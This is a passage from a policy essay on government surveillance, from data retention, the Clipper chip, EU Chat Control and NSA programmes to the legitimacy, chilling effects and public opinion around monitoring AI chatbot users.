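Data retention continued after the ruling. Britain passed an emergency law within about three months so that companies would keep storing the records, and other countries kept their own rules. In 2016 the EU court ruled against national laws requiring general retention. In 2020 it allowed governments to order general retention temporarily when they face a serious threat to national security.

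### From the Clipper chip to Apple

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in the conversation have the key, so the company carrying the message can't read it even if a court orders it to.

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Officials wanted to give the public strong encryption without losing the ability to tap criminals' phones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it only to investigators with legal authority.

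In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that users of the Clipper chip could prevent the government from decrypting their calls. Each chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to identify the key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 (2^16) attempts on average. The call would still have the chip's strong, government-designed encryption, but the government couldn't decrypt it. Few people bought the chip, and within a few years the government abandoned it.

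Clipper therefore left no record of crimes solved, but other built-in access systems have provided evidence of the risks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A 1994 law requires US phone companies to make wiretapping possible. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers had broken into several of these companies, reportedly including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

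Under a 2016 law, British ministers can secretly order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In February 2025 the press revealed that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users in other countries. The law barred Apple from confirming that the order existed.

Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. Millions of people lost the option of better protection from hackers, while criminals could store their files elsewhere. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but the press later reported a new order limited to British users. No independent reviewer has published an assessment of what either order achieved.

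Most AI providers don't present the same obstacle, because their models need to process a prompt to answer it. The closest equivalents are no-retention agreements and sealed hardware that the operator can't look into. A government that banned these to make monitoring easier would also weaken protections for hospitals and law firms that have good reasons to use them.

### Scanning messages for child abuse material

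In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and the grooming of children. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. It covered end-to-end encrypted services, which would have had to scan messages before encrypting them.

A temporary EU law from 2021 allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. Scanning finds real abuse material, but the European Commission could not establish in its 2023 review whether the law was proportionate, because companies and governments had supplied too little comparable data. German federal police received about 206,000 reports from the American centre NCMEC in 2024, and nearly half did not concern anything illegal under German law.

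A mistake can seriously harm the person involved. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but he didn't get the account back.

In November 2025 the EU's governments agreed to drop the explicit obligation to scan all private messages. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic who argued that the new text would indirectly pressure services to scan, by rewarding or penalising them depending on whether they did so "voluntarily". The temporary message-scanning law lapsed in April 2026, and by June governments were trying to revive it, according to Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). A new version passed in July and is valid until 3 April 2028.

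Negotiations on permanent rules have centred on whom companies should scan. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports that the governments want to let companies choose whether to scan all their users, while the European Parliament wants to require scanning, but only of suspects. The sixth round of talks, at the end of September, failed to settle the question, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

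By late November negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the EU's proposed Chat Control law. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they still disagreed about whether voluntary scanning could cover grooming and previously unknown material, and whether a judge should have to approve scanning. Governments' representatives were due to discuss their position on 2 December, before the next negotiating round on 8 December. Breyer, a campaigner against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter opposing indiscriminate scanning.

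### Did targeted programmes find more than bulk ones?

The subway plot is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two programmes, because the NSA used both in the same investigation. It uncovered the plot by monitoring one courier's emails under Section 702. The Section 215 database, which covered nearly everyone's calls, added one phone number. The difference is similar across all the cases the board examined, with about 30 initial leads from Section 702 and arguably one from Section 215.

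However, the programmes differed in what they collected as well as in how many people they covered. Section 702 gave analysts the contents of messages, while Section 215 gave them only lists of calls. The narrower phone programme that began in 2015 was targeted, as Section 702 was, but it also found very little. Being able to read the messages may have mattered as much as choosing the right people.

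British experience offers some support for bulk collection. In 2016 an independent review with access to secret files concluded that Britain's bulk collection of phone records was useful to its intelligence agencies. The security service MI5 made 20,042 applications to search such records in 2015, whereas the NSA started searches from only about 300 numbers a year. Britain kept the data for 12 months, while the NSA kept its data for five years. Frequent use doesn't prove that the records were necessary, but the American results may not apply to every bulk programme.

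Governments would find it hard to repeat Section 702's success by monitoring AI users. The NSA noticed Zazi because he wrote to someone it was already watching. The man in Lyon writes only to a chatbot, so investigators can't find him through a known terrorist's messages. A targeted programme would need another starting point, such as a tip from a relative, a ban by another company or an application to use a restricted biology model.

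Secret successes could change these conclusions, but they seem unlikely for Section 215, since the agencies had every reason to show the board their best cases. Outsiders have no evidence either way about the British orders to Apple. The comparison also rests on a handful of programmes in democracies. Most of these programmes attracted scrutiny because of a leak or a lawsuit, so the comparison may miss successful, uncontroversial ones that never became public.

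### Why people lost trust, and what happened next

Secrecy did much to damage public trust in the NSA's phone records program. An ordinary reader of Section 215 of the Patriot Act would not have guessed that it allowed the agency to collect everybody's call records, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the government should have said so publicly when Congress renewed the law. But openness doesn't guarantee trust. Europe's Data Retention Directive was public from the beginning, and people in several countries still challenged it in court because they objected to the collection itself.

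Trust also depends on who controls a programme. Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed in the spring of 2026, after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. The powers had not changed, but many members of Congress no longer trusted the people who would use them. A law that let officials read AI conversations would face the same problem after every election.

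Formally ending a programme often changed less than people expected. European countries kept storing phone records under national laws, Section 702 collection continued after its statute expired, and the EU reinstated its temporary scanning law within months. Only the American phone programme really ended, and by then the NSA had stopped using it. Expiry dates were still useful, because each renewal gave critics a chance to demand reforms.

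### Who found the abuses

Internal checks found most of the rule-breaking. The NSA and the Justice Department reported the improper phone searches to the surveillance court, and Justice Department audits uncovered many of the FBI's improper searches. Those checks worked because the systems recorded who had searched for what. Anthropic records each time its staff open a business customer's logs, and those records could serve the same purpose.

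Insiders were much less likely to ask whether a programme was lawful or useful at all. The surveillance court heard only from the government and kept approving the phone programme for years. The public debate started only after a leak, and only then did a board with access to the files test the government's success stories. In Europe, campaigners and national courts brought the case against data retention. A researcher outside government found the flaw in Clipper.

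Governments can also leave an independent reviewer unable to work. The American board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, while the NSA was collecting phone records every day. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one person on a board that needs three to make decisions. A law that relied on a similar board to supervise the monitoring of AI users could suspend the monitoring whenever the board had too few members to act.

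## When monitoring is legitimate and what it costs

Even if a monitoring law is properly passed, backed by voters in an election and effective at catching criminals, people may still ask what gives officials the right to read their conversations. Political philosophers call that right legitimacy. A court ruling that the law is constitutional does not settle the question, because constitutions sometimes permit things that no government has a right to do.

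### Lawful, popular or effective without being legitimate

Apartheid South Africa's pass laws required Black South Africans to carry identity documents and let the police arrest anyone who couldn't produce them. The laws were valid under the country's legal system but had no legitimacy, because the people who had to carry the documents could not vote for the parliament that required them.

Legitimacy also differs from public approval. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, 2015) cites Pew polls on the US government's phone and internet surveillance. In July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden's disclosures, 50% of Americans approved of it and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, 53% disapproved. If approval determined legitimacy, the surveillance would have become illegitimate between those polls, even though the programmes were much the same.

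Widespread public concern is a good reason for a government to act, but it does not entitle the government to any particular power. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) found that more than 70% of 1,454 Canadians were concerned about every major chatbot risk in its survey, and concluded that this provides "democratic legitimacy for mandatory intervention". One of those risks was privacy violations, which concerned 79%.

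Monitoring does not become legitimate because it succeeds. Suppose a retired detective secretly opens her neighbours' post, finds a letter in which one of them plans a poisoning, and prevents the murder. She still had no right to open the post, and preventing the murder does not give her the right to open more.

### Six conditions

Writers on surveillance and political authority have proposed many tests of legitimacy. Six apply directly to a monitoring law: public authorisation, necessity, proportionality, equal treatment, accountability and a way to contest decisions.

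Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, defends the first. He argues that before officials search large groups of people they don't suspect, a legislature should authorise the search in a public statute. He also wants the search to apply evenly to everyone in the group, partly because lawmakers who must live under a rule have a reason to keep it mild. But a vote is not enough. John Rawls held in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that state power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to accept. A law to scan only Muslims' chats would fail that test however large its majority.

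Kevin Macnish, a philosopher of surveillance, adapts necessity and proportionality from just war theory. A measure is necessary if nothing less intrusive would work, and proportionate if it does not do too much harm for the good it achieves. If reading everyone's chats were the only way to catch people who use chatbots to write spam, it would be necessary for that purpose but disproportionate.

The case for accountability and contestation comes mainly from Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere at will, even without using it. A kind slave owner still dominates the slave, because the owner could become cruel at any time. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if they can effectively challenge what it does. Accountability alone doesn't guarantee this. A board that audits a company's flags in private may hold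 the company to account, but it doesn't give a wrongly banned virologist a way to challenge the ban.

Some philosophers would shorten the list. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. An agency that understood pathogens well might meet that standard without much public debate. But outsiders can't tell whether a secretive agency has the expertise it claims, so in practice someone also has to check whether it meets Raz's test. A. John Simmons is much more demanding. He thinks a state has a right to rule only the people who have actually consented to it. Hardly any state can show such consent, though AI companies do have a record of every user clicking "agree" to their terms.

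### Does accepting the terms count as consent?

John Locke thought that even someone just travelling on a country's roads tacitly consented to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Consent carries weight only if people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without giving up too much. Many chatbot users don't know what they are agreeing to. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026), only 25% of those surveyed knew that the government can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells private chat and benefits from such findings, but this one is easy to believe. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that only one assistant, Google's Gemini, prominently warns people not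 to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. De Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether a privacy policy secures valid consent even for the companies' own monitoring.

Users who let a company read their conversations have not agreed to let the state read them, just as a tenant who lets the landlord in to fix the boiler has not agreed to a police search. And if a law required every provider to monitor its users, people could no longer refuse by switching providers. Consent is therefore weakest as a justification when a government makes monitoring compulsory, and public authorisation has to justify it instead.

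*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how notice and consent affect whether users find it appropriate to share their conversations. Each of 300 American ChatGPT users read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their conversations, with the recipient, purpose and safeguards varied at random. They rated the appropriateness of each scenario from 0 to 100, and the average was 37.6. Compared with asking for consent in advance, not informing people lowered the rating by about 4 points, while informing them without asking made no detectable difference.

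Participants also found it no more acceptable to share chats to fight terrorism than to improve the product, and no more or less acceptable to share them with a government agency than with a hospital. These were quick reactions to hypothetical cases, the sample had too many Democrats and graduates, and the effects were small. Still, the results don't support the idea that people will forgive secret government access because of its purpose.

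### What people stop doing when they feel watched

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they believe someone is watching. The best-known studies use Snowden's disclosures of June 2013 because public knowledge of government surveillance changed that month while the surveillance itself did not.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney then fitted this equation:

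views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since June 2013

Here *after* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, so *c* measures the sudden change in views and *d* measures the change in the long-term trend. Excluding the article on Hamas, *c* was about −694,000 views, a drop of just under 25%. The trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

Wikipedia lost readers in general that month, so the comparisons matter as much as the headline figure.

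| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate fall, June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (47 articles, without Hamas) | Just under 25% | Yes |
| Terrorism (the 30 most privacy-sensitive) | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All articles | 15% | Yes |

Subtracting the general fall leaves about 10 percentage points that surveillance might explain. The domestic security articles complicate the comparison because their traffic fell 19%, not far from the 26% fall for the terrorism articles. After a statistical correction for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next, the falls are 7% for the domestic security articles and 25% for the terrorism articles.

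The evidence for a lasting chill is weaker. Readers rushed to the Hamas article during the Gaza conflicts of 2012 and 2014. If that article is included in the data, the immediate fall in page views grows to over 30%, but the change in trend is no longer statistically significant. Penney also counted page views, not people, and had no true control group because the news reached everyone.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Marthews and Tucker, examines Google searches in 11 countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one of 282 search terms by how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. The paper reports that searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and mostly outside the United States.

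Google publishes only an index of each term's relative popularity, so nobody can convert the 10% into a number of searches. Penney gives 5% from the same research. StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, pointed out that other categories of search had fallen similarly, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to fear of the government. The two researchers' differing expectations before the study count slightly in its favour. Marthews, who runs a campaign group, expected an effect, while Tucker recalls in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that she expected none.

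Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University, ran an experiment instead. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq, after subtly reminding some of them about government surveillance. People who supported or tolerated surveillance, who were the majority, became less willing to speak out when they thought most others disagreed with them. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the traffic studies. But the sample was small, the result differed between subgroups, and participants only said how they would respond to one post. Chatbot users also differ from Facebook users in that they have no audience of friends who might disapprove.

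Other work found a smaller effect. In a study of Microsoft Bing searches that Penney summarises, users' new privacy habits "faded quickly". Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoided lawful reading after June 2013, perhaps enough to cut traffic on sensitive subjects by 5 or 10%, but they don't establish how long the avoidance lasted.

The possible loss is different for chatbots, because many people tell them things they won't tell anyone else. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people who had recently had mental health problems. They had most often turned to AI because of the consequences they thought confiding in people would have, not because they couldn't get care. Confiding in a chatbot also carries a risk if it might call the police.

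Worry about privacy doesn't always change behaviour, however. Of the ChatGPT users in the study by Tran and colleagues, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive and most doubted they would stay private, yet 47% discussed their health and 27% sought mental health support. If 27% of a billion users sought such support and a monitoring law deterred 5% of them, about 13 million people would lose it. Not all of them would be worse off, since people in the 2026 survey who had recently had suicidal thoughts also reported more harmful experiences with chatbots. A better estimate would come from telling a random half of users that reviewers may pass threats to the police, then comparing what the two halves discuss.

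### What the public says it wants

Poll results differ greatly depending on whether the questions mention danger or surveillance. In March 2026, a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether AI companies should have to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Of those polled, 32% said yes even if the activity was only "potentially" illegal, 45% said yes if it was illegal, and 9% said no. The news site The Logic surveyed its own subscribers and found that 77% favoured compulsory reporting of suspected imminent violence (El Shennawy, 2026), but those subscribers chose to respond and are hardly typical of Canadians.

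A duty to report only illegal activity, the most popular answer in the Angus Reid poll, might have missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because describing a shooting to a chatbot is usually not a crime.

Americans sound much more protective of privacy, although they were asked different questions. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) found that 62% wanted technology companies to put customers' privacy first, while 20% preferred that they cooperate with the government against terrorism and crime. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 70% think using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. Someone could hold all these views consistently if they wanted companies to report threats they come across and judges to control all other monitoring.

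Public support for sharing data also depends on which agency asks for it. In the YouGov poll, 16% said companies should never share data with the FBI, while 31% said the same of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans distrust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust companies. Canadians, by contrast, trust the government more than businesses on privacy. Osman's *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (2026) reports that 62% believe the government respects their rights and 40% believe businesses do.

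### New uses and unequal burdens

Function creep happens when a monitoring system is later used for purposes other than the one that justified it. Singapore promised that its Covid-19 app would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain the data and had already done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime.

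Each step can be reasonable. Few people would want a murderer to go free because the evidence was in a health database. But the same reasoning applies to the next crime, and once a system exists, adding a new use takes almost no effort. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that governments with the power to demand personal data will always find a reason to use it. "Always" is too strong, but the risk grows over time. If a legislature had a 10% chance each year of adding a purpose, it would have a 65% chance of adding at least one within ten years (1 − 0.9^10).

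Monitoring would burden some users more than others. A classifier for biological weapons would mostly flag biologists, and one for violent threats would flag crime writers and people in distress. Businesses can often negotiate shorter data retention or keep their own logs, which someone with a free account can't do. The people most willing to accept reporting may also expect it to affect them least. In the Angus Reid Institute poll, 46% of women aged 55 and over wanted companies to report even potentially illegal activity, compared with 17% of men under 35, who tend to use chatbots more. Slobogin argues that lawmakers will restrain a search they must undergo themselves, but this argument is weak if the search rarely affects people like them.

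### Companies and governments that need each other

A provider that depends on the state's goodwill may agree to requests it could refuse. De Mello Barreto recalls that Mark Zuckerberg regretted yielding to official pressure to remove posts during the pandemic. AI companies are at least as exposed to such pressure, since the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. An official with that power may be able to get information about a user by asking informally, without a warrant. Nobody would have authorised the arrangement, and the user could not contest it.

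Small companies have even less power to resist. The FBI ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service that Snowden used, to hand over keys that would have opened every customer's account. Tucker (2022) recounts in *Effects of Government Surveillance on Competition* that the owner eventually handed them over and closed the service the next day. Marthews and Tucker argue that governments that run surveillance programmes may come to favour established companies. A government can deal more easily with three large AI providers than with 300 small ones, and a costly monitoring duty would help keep the number of providers low.

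The state depends on the companies too, because they hold the logs and understand the classifiers. This mutual dependence lets each side blame the other. After Tumbler Ridge, ministers criticised OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, though no law had set one. Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, told Osman that companies already monitor conversations and that the public doesn't know "how and by whom and under what terms". On that view, a public law could make existing monitoring more legitimate if it restrained the companies as well as directing them.

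### The cost of doing nothing

People also expect a state to protect them. Thomas Hobbes thought that subjects owe the sovereign obedience only as long as it can keep them safe. Bernard Williams, a far more liberal modern philosopher, agreed that securing order and safety is the first political question, and that a state can't be legitimate without answering it. A government that knew people were using AI to plan mass murder and left the matter to companies' terms of service would be failing at its most basic task.

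Many Canadians already suspect such a failure. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026), 68% of respondents wanted heavy regulation of AI even if it slowed development, but three-quarters doubted that any government could keep up.

Inaction may also lead to worse laws later. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hannaford (2026) reports that after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government considered banning ChatGPT and two commentators called for a nationalised AI. Hannaford, who writes for a civil liberties group, opposes these proposals and Bill C-22. As introduced in March, that bill would let police obtain subscriber details on reasonable grounds to *suspect* a crime, instead of the stricter standard of reasonable grounds to *believe* in one. Canadian governments had sought such powers long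 before the shooting, so it doesn't fully explain the bill, but an attack makes such laws easier to pass.

This is a strong argument for doing something but a weaker one for monitoring users, because a government can also protect people by screening DNA orders or getting software makers to fix flaws faster. The risk of harsher laws after an attack is a reason both for and against monitoring, because a panicked legislature can expand an existing scanning system much faster than it can build one. A government can usefully set limits before an attack, while nobody is frightened, such as who must approve access and when emergency powers expire.

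### Four hard cases

Suppose a government secretly orders AI companies to scan every chat, a closed court approves, and within three years the system stops two serious attacks. The system has saved lives, but only a small group authorised it, and people it wrongly flagged can't challenge it because they don't know it exists. The privacy scholar Neil Richards regards secret surveillance as illegitimate for similar reasons.

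The risk of warning attackers, which officials would cite, justifies hiding the programme's details but not its existence. Everyone knows that the police can tap phones, yet the police still catch people that way because they don't announce whose phones they tap. An official who ordered one scan to stop an attack expected the next day might deserve forgiveness, but officials who ran a secret programme for three years had plenty of time to ask a legislature for approval.

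**Announced scanning for biological weapons only** would operate under a public statute that names the danger. A judge would have to approve any disclosure of a user's identity, and flagged users would be told afterwards and could appeal. This scheme could meet all six conditions, but nobody yet has the facts needed to judge whether it is necessary and proportionate. Officials would have to show that restricting the dangerous answers to vetted laboratories would not work as well, and that the expected benefit exceeds the cost, as in the break-even condition. They would also have to give flagged biologists a quick way to clear their names.

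Monitoring can also stop being necessary once attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model. The statute could therefore make the monitoring duty expire for each capability when an independent tester finds that capability in an open-weight model, unless the legislature votes to renew the duty.

**Identity checks for a cyber tier.** A security tester who applies for a less restricted model knows about the identity check and can keep the ordinary model if she declines, so her consent is meaningful. The check also reaches only people who want abilities that could do unusual harm. Its main weakness is unequal treatment, because a rule that accepts only passports shuts out honest testers who have none. The check would be legitimate if it accepted other forms of proof and an outside body reviewed rejected applications. It would need to be reconsidered if testers could no longer earn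 a living without the restricted tier, because they would not be free to decline.

**The same system under a hostile government.** Suppose voters approve the biological scanning law, it works as promised, and six years later a government that is hostile to its critics takes office. It adds "extremism" to the list of dangers to scan for. The scanners, the reviewers and the channel to the police are already in place, so the change takes weeks.

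Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept a thorough population register that recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and they murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. That was a much higher share than in France or Belgium, though historians also give other reasons for the difference. Pressures today are milder, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) describes American agencies using AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists.

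The new government's scanning is plainly illegitimate, since it punishes opposition and nobody could reasonably be expected to accept it. If a minister could always have rewritten the list alone, then by Pettit's argument users were subject to arbitrary power from the first day, even while decent people held the office. So the original statute should contain the list and require a new vote to extend it.

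That would not stop a government with a loyal majority and compliant courts. Such a government could also order companies to search the logs they already keep, even without an earlier monitoring law. A monitoring law adds most to the danger if it forces companies to collect names or keep conversations they would otherwise have deleted, because a later government can't search records that don't exist.
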